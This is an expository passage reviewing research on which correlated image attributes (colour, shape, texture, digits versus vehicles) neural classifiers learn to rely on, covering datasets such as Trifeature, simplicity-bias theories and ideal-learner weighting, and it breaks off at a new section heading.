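# Which of several correlated image attributes a classifier learns to use

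## Correlated attributes, match probability and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical operations with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network processes many pictures that people have labelled with the correct category, and an algorithm gradually changes the weights until the network's answers agree with the labels. The algorithm measures only this agreement. If every triangle in the training pictures is red and every trapezoid is orange, a network that sorts by colour agrees with the labels just as well as one that sorts by shape.

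*Attributes*, also called features or cues, are properties of an image that take one of several values, such as shape (triangle or square) and colour (red or blue). The *target attribute* is the one that defines the correct label. In photographs, several attributes usually predict the label, some always and some only part of the time. Researchers want to know which of them a trained network uses, and how this changes as two attributes become more strongly correlated. They have proposed three explanations: how easily a network can extract each attribute from the image, how strongly each attribute correlates with the label in training, and a bias found only in the network's final layer. Most researchers accept that several factors matter but disagree about which explains the most.

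### Why attributes go together

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch observed in *Principles of Categorization* that the attributes of real objects do not combine uniformly. For example, wings occur with feathers more often than with fur. Because cows graze, most photographs of them also show grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Human habits also create correlations. *ConceptScope* (2025), which presents a method for finding biases in image collections, lists burgers that appear together with french fries.

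Other correlations come from how the data was collected. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that appears on the scan. Since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well from the hospital alone. The token and pneumonia were correlated only because both varied by hospital.

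Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, trace many such cases to biased selection, which includes datasets where some groups far outnumber others. They also cite sampling noise, since a limited sample can contain a pattern that the wider population lacks. A larger sample should fix sampling noise, but it would not remove the correlation between cows and grass, because a million more photographs of cows would show about as much grass as the first thousand. Geirhos and colleagues report that even very large datasets still contain many correlations of this kind.

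### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the tides. Tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon. The correlation is spurious in this sense, but the brightness of the night might still predict the tide fairly well.

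Bell and Wang coded 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few defined spurious correlation causally. Others judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it carried over to new data, whether a person would use it, or whether using it did harm. These standards can give different results for the same correlation, and the one in the tide example easily carries over to new data.

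The second standard is the practical one for experiments on correlated attributes. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) states it in terms of attributes, calling a correlation between an attribute and the label spurious if it holds in the training distribution but not in the test distribution. An experimenter who builds both distributions can check this directly, without a theory of what causes what.

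Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule, learned by a network, that works on new images drawn in the same way as the training images but fails on images that differ systematically from them. The first condition excludes rules that only memorise the training images, and the second separates shortcuts from rules that work on both kinds of image.

A toy example from Geirhos and colleagues has two categories, stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could sort these pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A plain three-layer network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the category. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this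 shortcut, because it applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. The available shortcuts therefore depend on the network as well as the data.

People decide that shape is the right rule, and nothing in the training pictures marks it as such. The *core attribute* is the one the classifier's makers want it to use, and a *shortcut attribute* predicts the label in training but not in the conditions where the classifier is meant to work. Colour is a shortcut attribute for a program that should recognise triangles, but it might well be the core attribute for one that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones.

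Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, observe that writers use "spurious" and "shortcut" largely as synonyms, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds that the field still has no unified formal definition. Hermann and colleagues use "shortcut" for an attribute that is easier to extract than the core attribute but predicts the label less well. This definition relies on two separate quantities. *Predictivity* is how often an attribute, used alone, gives the correct training label. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract the attribute from the image, regardless of how well it predicts the label.

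### The Trifeature dataset

Researchers don't control how strongly attributes correlate in photographs, and often don't know. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, therefore created their own images. Each image in their Trifeature dataset contains one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. The shape occupies a 128 by 128 pixel square, which they rotated by up to 45 degrees either way and placed at random inside a 224 by 224 pixel image. They rotated the texture independently and kept its pattern fine enough to identify from a 10 by 10 pixel patch. The dataset has 100 renderings of each of the 1,000 combinations, so the three attributes are independent across the full pool of 100,000 images. *SynCo* (2026) also reports experiments on the same 1,000 combinations.

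To correlate two attributes, such as shape and colour, Hermann and Lampinen first paired their values at random: triangle with red, trapezoid with orange, and so on. They then chose a *match probability* $p$, the probability that an image's colour is the one paired with its shape, and sampled images from the pool so that the set had this probability. At a match probability of 0.5, half of the triangles are red and the rest are split evenly among the other nine colours, with about 5.6% of triangles in each. Texture stays independent of shape and colour.

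Each training set contained 4,900 images and used seven of the ten values of each attribute. The other three were held out to test the network on values absent from training. The total of 4,900 matches the most extreme case, in which shape completely determines colour. Seven shapes and seven textures then give only 49 combinations, and 100 renderings of each make 4,900 images.

Other researchers sample in the same way. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), for example, the second attribute is a thin coloured border around the picture. Each of ten classes has its own border colour, and a picture gets its class's colour with a set probability and a random wrong colour otherwise.

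### How much a correlated attribute gives away

Suppose that shape defines the label and a classifier uses only colour, answering "triangle" for red, "trapezoid" for orange and so on. It is right with probability $p$, so in this design the match probability of colour is also its predictivity.

Accuracy is one measure of what colour is worth. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, give another, the mutual information between the attribute and the label, which is the average number of bits by which knowing the one reduces uncertainty about the other. With $K$ equally common values and mismatches spread evenly, the derivation is short. Before anyone looks at the colour, the label is one of $K$ equally likely values, an uncertainty of $\log_2 K$ bits. Once the colour is known, the paired label has probability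 $p$ and each of the other $K-1$ labels has probability $(1-p)/(K-1)$. The uncertainty that remains is

$$p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{K-1}{1-p},$$

and subtracting it from $\log_2 K$ gives

$$I=\log_2 K-p\log_2\frac{1}{p}-(1-p)\log_2\frac{K-1}{1-p}.$$

For the ten colours and ten shapes of the full Trifeature pool, the numbers come out as follows.

| Match probability | Triangles that are red | Triangles in each other colour | Accuracy of a colour-only rule | Information in colour (bits) |
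|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5.6% | 50% | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 1.1% | 90% | 2.54 |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.32 |

At a match probability of 0.1, which is chance ($1/K$), colour carries no information about shape. At 0.5, a rule that uses only colour is five times as accurate as chance, but colour still supplies less than a quarter of the 3.32 bits needed to determine the label. Going from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.79 bits, slightly more than going from 0.1 to 0.5. Equal steps in match probability therefore add different amounts of information, so a curve that looks flat and then bends sharply when plotted against match probability may look much smoother when plotted against information.

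How much information an attribute carries about the label also depends on how many values the attribute has. Waterbirds is a widely used test set of bird photographs, labelled waterbird or landbird, pasted onto backgrounds that match the label 95% of the time in training. If the two labels were equally common, the background would carry 0.71 bits about the label. A ten-valued colour carries about as much at a match probability of only 0.5, which would be chance for a two-valued attribute.

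Predictivity and match probability differ when the target attribute does not always give the correct label. In Hermann and colleagues' synthetic data, the core attribute is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut attribute, also imperfect, has its own predictivity. The best possible classifier may then use both, because each provides some evidence that the other lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore count as bias only the reliance that exceeds an optimal classifier's. In Trifeature the target attribute is always right, so when shape is the target, a classifier that identifies it perfectly gains nothing from colour.

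### Whether a network represents an attribute and whether it uses it

"The network has learned colour" can mean either that someone could work out a picture's colour from the network's internal activity, or that the network's answers change when the colour changes. Writers often confuse the two meanings, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

*Decodability* measures how well an attribute can be read from a network's internal activity. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network, froze its weights, passed images through it and recorded the activations $h$ of one of its upper layers, a long list of numbers for each image. They then fitted a linear decoder to predict colour from $h$. The decoder computes a score $w_k\cdot h+b_k$ for each colour $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities, and fitting it changes only $w_k$ and $b_k$. Its accuracy on new images is the decodability of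 colour at that layer. With seven colours, chance accuracy is 14.3%.

The decoder's images need to have uncorrelated attributes, as Hermann and Lampinen's did. If every triangle were red, a decoder could score perfectly on colour by using shape alone.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out, however, that a linear decoder can succeed on any sufficiently rich transformation of an image, even a random one. A high score is therefore most informative when compared with the score for the same network before training. An attribute is enhanced if training raises its score above that baseline and suppressed if training lowers it.

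A network can also contain information that it doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested this on a vision transformer trained to count objects. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch, plus a summary token. Huang and Chang fitted linear decoders to the tokens. They also copied single tokens from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, the decoders predicted the total count from the tokens of patches with objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the decoders predicted the count poorly from the same tokens, yet copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from one to two. These results come from a single trained network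 and 20 pairs of images, so they show that both kinds of mismatch between decoding and use can occur, but not how often.

*Reliance* is how far the network's answers follow an attribute. Measuring it requires images in which the attributes indicate different classes, and a test set drawn the same way as the training set has few or none of these. At a match probability of 1, the colour rule and the shape rule give the same answer on every image, so a score on such a set cannot show which rule the network uses. At 0.9, the rules differ on one image in ten. A network that is right on every matched image and half of the mismatched ones scores 95%, and one that uses colour alone scores 90%. Either score could also come from a network that classifies by shape and makes a few errors.

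The usual remedy is the *conflict image*, a test image in which two attributes point to different labels. For a network trained on red triangles and orange trapezoids, a red trapezoid is a conflict image. Park and colleagues report how often the network gives the label of the core attribute on such images, and how often it gives the label of the other one. In one of their experiments, with four shapes and four textures, shape was the label and texture nearly always matched it. A small convolutional network trained in the normal way scored 89.4% on a matched test set, slightly more than the 87.7% scored by the same kind of network trained first on pictures with random textures. On conflict images, the first network named the correct shape 5.6% of the time and followed texture 87.9% of the time, while the second named the correct shape 81.2% of the time.

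Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments measured decodability. They tested reliance only in a separate experiment on strings of binary digits, where they made one attribute useless in the test data and checked how well the network did with the other. Their Trifeature results are therefore evidence about what networks represent, but they don't establish whether the networks' answers follow the same attributes.

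Because a network must give one answer to a conflict image, one that uses both attributes but gives colour slightly more weight can look as if it used colour alone. Park and colleagues therefore add images in which they remove or reduce the texture but leave the object visible, and others in which they degrade the object but leave the texture.

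## The view that the easiest attribute wins

If colour predicts the label better than shape does, a network may rely on colour for that reason alone. To separate ease of extraction from predictive power, several researchers have trained networks on images in which two or more attributes each predict the label perfectly, so predictive power can't explain a preference among them. The networks still showed clear preferences, mostly for the attribute that was easier by some separate measure.

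Hermann and Lampinen conclude that what a network represents depends on how predictive an attribute is, as well as how easy it is to learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) lists dominant classes and unequal correlations among the other causes of shortcuts, and uses training sets designed to remove both.

### Colour over shape, shape over texture

An untrained network has random weights, but its activations still carry a good deal of information about the image. Hermann and Lampinen fitted linear decoders to two untrained networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet is a fairly shallow convolutional network that ends in several fully connected layers, and ResNet-50 is much deeper. On Trifeature images, colour was the easiest attribute to decode in both networks, followed by shape and then texture. The decoder recovered colour perfectly from AlexNet's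 last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Decodability fell through AlexNet's fully connected layers, but the order stayed the same.

They then trained both networks on two kinds of redundant data. In one, shape and colour had a match probability of 1, and in the other, shape and texture did. The third attribute was always irrelevant to the label. When AlexNet learned from matched shapes and colours, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. When it learned from matched shapes and textures, shape was substantially more decodable than texture. The same attributes were substantially more decodable in ResNet-50. In every case, the attribute that was more decodable after training had also been more decodable before it.

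Training sometimes suppressed the less decodable of two matched attributes, making it harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network. When shape and colour matched, AlexNet suppressed shape in its last convolutional layer and first fully connected layer, and ResNet-50 suppressed it in the layer just before its classifier. When texture matched shape, AlexNet suppressed texture in its last convolutional layer. Training therefore suppressed an attribute that perfectly predicted the label, much as it suppressed attributes unrelated to the label.

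The state of a random network may matter so much partly because training preserves a lot of it. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks by checking which images produced similar activations in each. By this measure, a network trained on one attribute was more similar to an untrained network than to one trained on a different attribute.

These results cover only two pairs of attributes, and picking a winner at random in each pair would match the untrained order one time in four. The second architecture makes a coincidence less likely, but it was trained on the same kind of images. Colour was also easier to decode before training began, so its lead afterwards could partly be left over from that earlier lead, although the suppression of shape is harder to explain that way. Finally, the experiments measured how well each attribute can be decoded, not how much the classifier relies on it.

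### The diagonal training set

Scimeca and colleagues measured reliance with a four-step procedure. They named it after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists check whether a person can switch from one card-sorting rule to another.

1. Choose $K$ attributes and keep $L$ values of each. For a continuous attribute such as age, divide the range into $L$ intervals that hold equal numbers of images.
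2. Number the values of each attribute from 1 to $L$. Every image now has a place $(i_1,\dots,i_K)$ in a grid with $L^K$ cells.
3. Train the network only on the diagonal of the grid, where $i_1=i_2=\dots=i_K$, and use the shared number as the label. Let all other attributes vary at random.
4. Test the network on the whole grid and see which attribute its answers follow.

For example, a training set might contain red triangles labelled 1, green squares labelled 2 and blue ellipses labelled 3. A blue triangle, which is not in the training set, is a conflict image because the answer 1 matches its shape and the answer 3 matches its colour.

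For each attribute $k$, the score is the network's accuracy over the whole grid when attribute $k$ defines the correct label:

$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{c}\Pr\left[f(X_c)=i_k\right].$$

Here $f$ is the network, the sum runs over every cell $c=(i_1,\dots,i_K)$ of the grid, and $X_c$ is an image from that cell. Scimeca and colleagues prove that if a network relies entirely on one attribute, its score is 1 for that attribute and $1/L$ for every other. An average of probabilities equals 1 only if each of them does, so a score of 1 for attribute $k$ means that the network answers $i_k$ in every cell. When the same network is scored on another attribute $m$, its answer is right only where $i_m=i_k$. Each value of $i_k$ occurs equally often with each of the $L$ values of $i_m$, so this happens in $L^{K-1}$ of the $L^K$ cells, a share of $1/L$.

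In the example, a network that uses only colour is right in all nine cells if colour defines the label, but only in the three diagonal cells if shape does. No network can score 1 under both definitions of the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) later used the same design to train and test groups of networks.

### Preferences in three architectures

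Scimeca and colleagues applied the test to three different kinds of network: a plain feedforward network with five hidden layers, a small convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer. They trained each one from ten random starting points.

Their first set of images came from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, to which they added colour. The four attributes were colour, scale, shape and orientation, each with three values. All three architectures relied mainly on colour, with scores near 100%. The feedforward network and the transformer scored 33.3% on the other attributes, as the proof requires for total reliance on colour. ResNet20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the matched set, scale became the dominant attribute and the rest kept their order.

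The second set came from UTKFace, which contains 33,488 photographs of faces annotated for age, gender and ethnicity. When each attribute had two values, networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. The order was the same in all three architectures, but no attribute dominated as colour had. None of the three attributes could account for the networks' perfect accuracy on diagonal images, and Scimeca and colleagues infer that the networks also used an unlabelled attribute. This is a general difficulty with photographs, because an experimenter can match the labelled attributes perfectly and still leave an easier one in the picture.

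The agreement between architectures suggests that the order depends mainly on the attributes, but architectures may not agree on every attribute. In the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, position was an easy shortcut for a fully connected network but unavailable to a convolutional one.

### Which solutions training can reach

Training reduces the *loss*, which measures how badly a network's outputs fit the labels. Many settings of the weights give almost zero loss on the diagonal set, including some that classify by colour and some that classify by orientation. Scimeca and colleagues asked whether the settings that classify by colour take up more of the space of possible weights. Ordinary training on the diagonal rarely produces a network that relies on orientation, so they made one by training on the whole grid with orientation as the label. They did the same for each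 of the other attributes and compared the resulting ResNet20 networks in three ways.

They first plotted how the diagonal loss changes as the weights move away from each solution in random directions. The surface around the colour solution was wide and flat, while the orientation solution lay in a narrow, steep valley. The pattern was weaker for faces and didn't fully match the networks' preferences. The estimated curvature was higher around the gender solution than around the age solution, although networks relied more on gender.

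Next they moved each network's weights a random distance from its solution, retrained it on the diagonal set for 50 passes through the data, and checked whether it still relied on the same attribute. The distance at which the network stopped relying on that attribute measures the size of the region from which training leads back to it. Networks that started far from the colour solution still returned to colour. As the starting distance from the other solutions grew, more networks switched to colour.

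Finally, they connected pairs of solutions with curved paths along which the diagonal loss stays near zero. Somewhere on each path the network must switch from one attribute to the other, and the switch was usually abrupt. On the path from colour to orientation, it happened near the orientation end, so the network used colour along most of the path.

These results fit the idea that training finds colour rules because there are more of them. They fit it less well in the middle of the order, where shape had a larger region around it than scale did, but the networks relied more on scale.

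### Short descriptions

To explain why some rules would be more abundant, Scimeca and colleagues turned to *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They define the complexity of an attribute as that of the simplest function $f$ that sorts the training images by it with a loss below some small threshold $\delta$:

$$K(\text{attribute})=\min_{f:\ \text{loss}(f)<\delta}K(f).$$

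No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so they used a practical measure instead. They trained ResNet20 networks of different widths on one attribute at a time and recorded how many parameters a network needed to bring its training error below 1%. The results for DSprites appear below, next to the other two rankings.

| Attribute | Order of reliance | Order by size of region | Parameters needed |
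|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1 | 1,200 |
| Scale | 2 | 3 | 4,600 |
| Shape | 3 | 2 | 17,600 |
| Orientation | 4 | 4 | more than 273,000 |

The order of the attributes by parameter count exactly matches their order by reliance. Four attributes can be ordered in 24 ways, so a chance match is unlikely, but the result comes from only one dataset and one family of networks.

The link from complexity to abundance comes from earlier theoretical work. If someone draws a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ satisfies roughly

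$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $a$ is positive and neither constant depends on $f$. Each additional $1/a$ bits of description halves the ceiling on a function's probability. Colour rules have short descriptions and may therefore be common, while orientation rules have long ones and must be rare.

This argument has two gaps. The inequality sets only an upper limit, so it guarantees that complicated functions are rare but not that any particular simple function is common. It also describes randomly drawn weights, whereas training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss. The experiments on regions and paths partly address the second gap because they examine solutions that training can reach.

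The bias towards simple functions also depends on the network's design and initial weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews several lines of evidence for this bias on functions of binary inputs, but also describes how it fades in deep networks that use tanh or erf between layers and start with widely spread weights. People seldom train networks this way, but doing so would be a good test of the explanation. If colour wins because simple functions are abundant, its advantage should shrink in networks where simple functions are less abundant.

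### Counting the pieces of a boundary

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity in a way they could build into the data. They counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from one attribute alone. Suppose an attribute is a single number. If one class has positive values and the other has negative values, one cut separates them. If the classes alternate across five stretches of the number line, an arrangement they call a 5-slab, the boundary needs four cuts.

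One of their synthetic datasets had 50 such numbers per example, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One was separable by a single cut, and the other 49 were arranged as 5-slabs. To see which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across test examples. Shuffling the single-cut number reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others at once changed nothing, including the network's confidence in its answers. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way.

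In one variation, the researchers removed the single-cut number, and the networks reached 100% accuracy with the 5-slabs, so they were large enough and had enough data to learn the harder rule. In another, the simplest number was a 5-slab and all the others were 7-slabs, and the networks relied only on the 5-slab, so their choice depended on how simple an attribute was relative to the others.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer. Each example in their idealised data has $d$ numbers. One needs a single cut to separate the classes, one is a 3-slab, and the rest are noise. After brief training, the weights on the single-cut number are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the 3-slab.

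A simple calculation gives the intuition. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The single-cut number $x_1$ equals $y$, so $yx_1$ is always 1 and every example pushes the corresponding weight in the same direction. The 3-slab $x_2$ is 0 for one class and either $+1$ or $-1$ for the other. If those two values are equally common, $yx_2$ averages to zero and the pushes cancel out. A network could still learn the 3-slab by combining several hidden units, but by then it already fits the labels using $x_1$. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) gives a similar account of the proof, in which the gradients for the simple attribute keep growing while those for the complex one fluctuate.

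### Digits joined to vehicles

For a test on images, Shah and colleagues joined pictures from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Pictures in one class had a handwritten zero above a car, and pictures in the other had a one above a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers trained four standard image networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on 50,000 of these pictures.

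All four networks reached 100% accuracy and relied only on the digit. Replacing the vehicle half with a random one left their outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digit with a random one reduced their accuracy to about chance. GoogLeNet could learn to recognize the vehicles, scoring 95.4% when it had to tell cars from trucks without any digits. Two common remedies, combining several separately trained networks and training on images altered slightly to cause mistakes, also failed on these datasets.

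The joined pictures are slightly weaker evidence than the synthetic numbers. The vehicle predicts the label perfectly by construction, but a network got only 95.4% accuracy from it, compared with 100% from the digit. The digit was therefore both easier and, in practice, slightly more reliable. In the synthetic data, either kind of number could give 100%, and the preference for the simple one was just as extreme. That preference persisted even when the researchers made the simple number slightly less reliable than the others.

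Shah and colleagues present the wider significance of their findings as a conjecture, and they say explicitly that their failed remedies don't prove that none exists. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, offers a remedy that works on the same pictures, at least for a small network with four fully connected layers. The method trains the network repeatedly on the same data and blocks part of what it learned each time:

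1. Train the network normally until it converges.
2. For each weight matrix $W$, find the three input directions to which it responds most strongly, by a standard technique called singular value decomposition, and store them as the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Reset the weights and train again, but remove from every update the part that lies along the stored directions, by replacing the gradient $\nabla W$ with $\nabla W(I-VV^\top)$. Do the same to the weights themselves.
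4. Add the new network's three strongest directions to $V$ and repeat.

Yunis tested each network by replacing the digit or the vehicle with one from the other class while keeping the original label. In the early rounds, replacing the digit produced nearly 100% errors and replacing the vehicle had no effect, as the earlier experiments would suggest. In later rounds, replacing the vehicle produced errors above 70%, so the networks had come to rely heavily on it.

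The first layer's strongest directions initially looked like detectors for the two digits, then picked out finer and finer curves within the digits. The networks began to use the vehicles only once little usable digit information was left, and accuracy on new images fell over the rounds. So a network trained on the joined pictures can learn to use the vehicles, but here it did so only after the method had blocked the digits, the easier attribute. This result is compatible with the view that the easier attribute wins when nothing interferes.

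Yunis also fitted linear decoders to the networks' middle layers. The decoders distinguished cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy for five early networks and 69.3% for five late ones. The difference is barely larger than the reported uncertainty of 3.9 points in the second figure, and Yunis warns that both figures may be too high because the decoder was nearly as large as the networks themselves. Still, the first figure suggests that networks can represent something about the vehicles without using it in their answers. This is relevant to reports that retraining only the last layer can recover a neglected attribute.

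The method did not carry over to a larger network. Yunis trained groups of ResNet18 networks on small versions of the ImageNet photographs and tested how useful their activations were for classifying a different set of images. Groups trained with blocked directions scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting points. Yunis suspects that the blocked networks rediscovered the same attributes in rearranged form. A penalty on similar activations raised the score to 35.7%, but that experiment didn't involve two attributes with a known correlation.

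### What "easy" means, and whether it predicts anything

The claim that networks use the easiest attribute is circular unless researchers can measure ease without first checking which attribute the network used. They have defined ease in several ways, and some definitions meet this condition better than others.

| Meaning of "easy" | How to measure it | What it has predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable before training | Fit a linear decoder to the untrained network | The winner in two Trifeature pairs |
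| Few linear pieces | Count the cuts that the best boundary needs | The winner in synthetic data |
| Short description | Find the smallest network that can learn the attribute alone | The order of four DSprites attributes |
| Distinctive frequencies | Compare the average spectra of the classes | Which classes a network learns first |
| Large share of variance | Compute it from the pixels | Reliance on colour in one set of coloured digits |

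Decodability before training is the most practical of these measures because it takes the architecture into account without requiring the network to be trained. Hermann and Lampinen recommend it as a low-compute way to predict which attributes a network might use. But it needs images with independent, labelled attributes, so it can't rank attributes that nobody has identified.

The number of linear pieces gives an exact prediction in the synthetic data, where the experimenters chose that number. For the joined pictures, Shah and colleagues treat digits as the counterpart of the single-cut number and vehicles as the counterpart of the slabs. This ranking rests on analogy, and nobody counted the pieces, though most people would agree that the digits are simpler. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue that because the field has no general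 and rigorous definition of an attribute, researchers have demonstrated the bias on partly artificial images, where attributes are easier to define. Their own definition covers only networks with one hidden layer.

Description length can in principle rank any attribute that has labels. The parameter counts for DSprites came from training on each attribute separately, so they could have disagreed with the preferences on the diagonal set, but they agreed. Scimeca and colleagues made no such counts for the faces, and they infer that ethnicity is a simple attribute from the networks' preference for it.

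Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, develop description length into a theory that also includes the amount of training data. They treat learning as compression, in which the total cost of a rule $h$ for a dataset $D$ has two parts:

$$\text{cost}=L(h)+L(D\mid h).$$

The first term, $L(h)$, is the length of the rule, and the second is the length of the information still needed to recover the labels given the rule. If colour and shape both predict the label perfectly, the second term is zero for both, and the shorter rule wins however many images there are. If the shorter rule makes mistakes, the information needed to correct them grows with the number of images while $L(h)$ stays fixed. The theory therefore predicts that with enough data a network will switch to the longer, more accurate rule. If researchers can estimate the lengths in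 advance, they can use the theory to predict which attribute a network will learn, rather than only naming that attribute the easiest afterwards.

Frequency is how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image, so broad patches of colour have low frequencies and fine texture has high ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* identifies low frequencies as the simple attributes and reports that networks can learn from high frequencies once the low ones no longer compete. The Trifeature results seem to fit this view, since colour fills the whole shape and the textures are fine patterns.

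Low frequencies aren't always the easiest to learn. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues built four datasets, each with one class that contained frequencies from only a single band. The band ranged from the lowest in the first dataset to the highest in the last. A ResNet18 network learned the single-band class first in all four. They then compared the average spectra of ten classes of ImageNet photographs. Hummingbird pictures had unusually low energy at almost every frequency, and zebra pictures had unusually high energy at middle and high frequencies. The network learned these two classes faster than the others. This comparison needs only the images and predicts which class a network will learn first. It can't predict which of two perfectly correlated attributes the network will use for the same class unless the attributes are first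 separated.

The share of variance an attribute accounts for can also be calculated before training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* calculates it for colour in a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour matched the label 90% of the time. It divides the variation between the average red image and the average green image by the total variation of all the pixels, and gets 25.43%. The paper argues that networks pick up such high-variance attributes early in training. Variance alone can't fully measure how easy an attribute is to learn, because it depends on how large and bright the attribute appears in the picture. A large but intricate pattern could have high variance and still require a complicated rule.

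These measures can disagree. An attribute could be easy to decode from a random network yet account for little of the pixel variance, or have a short description yet lie in high frequencies. Colour is easy by most of the measures, so it does little to distinguish them. Scale and shape in DSprites would be more useful, because scale ranks as easier by parameter count and shape ranks as easier by the regions around the solutions. The networks learned to use scale.

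## The view that the training correlation decides

Outside experiments with perfectly matched attributes, some attributes usually predict the label better than others, and a network may use whichever predicts it best. On this view, how often each attribute matches the label in the training data explains most of which attributes a network relies on. An ideal statistical learner would behave in much the same way.

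### How an ideal learner weighs two attributes

Suppose a label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. Each attribute $x_i$ is also $+1$ or $-1$ and equals the label with probability $p_i$, and once the label is fixed the attributes err independently. A value of $x_i=+1$ is then $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely under the label $+1$ as under $-1$. Because the errors are independent, these ratios multiply and their logarithms add:

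$$\log\frac{P(y=+1\mid x)}{P(y=-1\mid x)}=\sum_i x_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The best guess is the sign of this sum, so the ideal weight of an attribute is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982 as a way to combine experts' opinions.

An attribute that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of $\log 9\approx 2.20$, and one that is right 80% of the time gets $\log 4\approx 1.39$. The odds are 36 to 1 that they are right when they agree, and 9 to 4 in favour of the 90% attribute when they disagree, a probability of 69%. The ideal learner therefore always follows the 90% attribute, and its accuracy is 90%, the same as it would be without the weaker attribute, which changes only its confidence. The same would be true if the attributes were right 81% and 80% of the time, so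 even a tiny difference in predictivity should decide every answer on conflict images. With a third attribute, the ideal learner no longer always follows the strongest one. Two 80% attributes that agree have a combined weight of 2.77, which is more than the 90% attribute's 2.20, and using all three raises accuracy to 92.8%.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the rule to $K$ equally likely classes. They use it to combine the answers of several language models, but the mathematics is the same for attributes whose errors fall evenly on the wrong classes. Their weight is equivalent to

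$$w=\log\frac{(K-1)\,p}{1-p},$$

which is zero at chance, where $p=1/K$. With ten classes it is 1.10 at a match probability of 0.25, 2.20 at 0.5 and 3.30 at 0.75, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. A ten-valued texture with a match probability of 0.5 therefore deserves as much weight as a two-valued one at 0.9.

At $p=1$ the weight is infinite. If shape always gives the correct label, an ideal learner gains nothing from using a colour that matches the label 90% or even 99% of the time. If colour also always matches, the rule does not determine which one the learner uses.

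All this assumes that the learner can recognise each attribute without error. A network that recognises the shape in only 60% of images can use it to predict the label in only 60% of them, even if shape defines the label perfectly. It would do better to use a colour that matches the label in 75% of images, at least until it gets better at recognising shapes.

### Models that keep using a partial attribute

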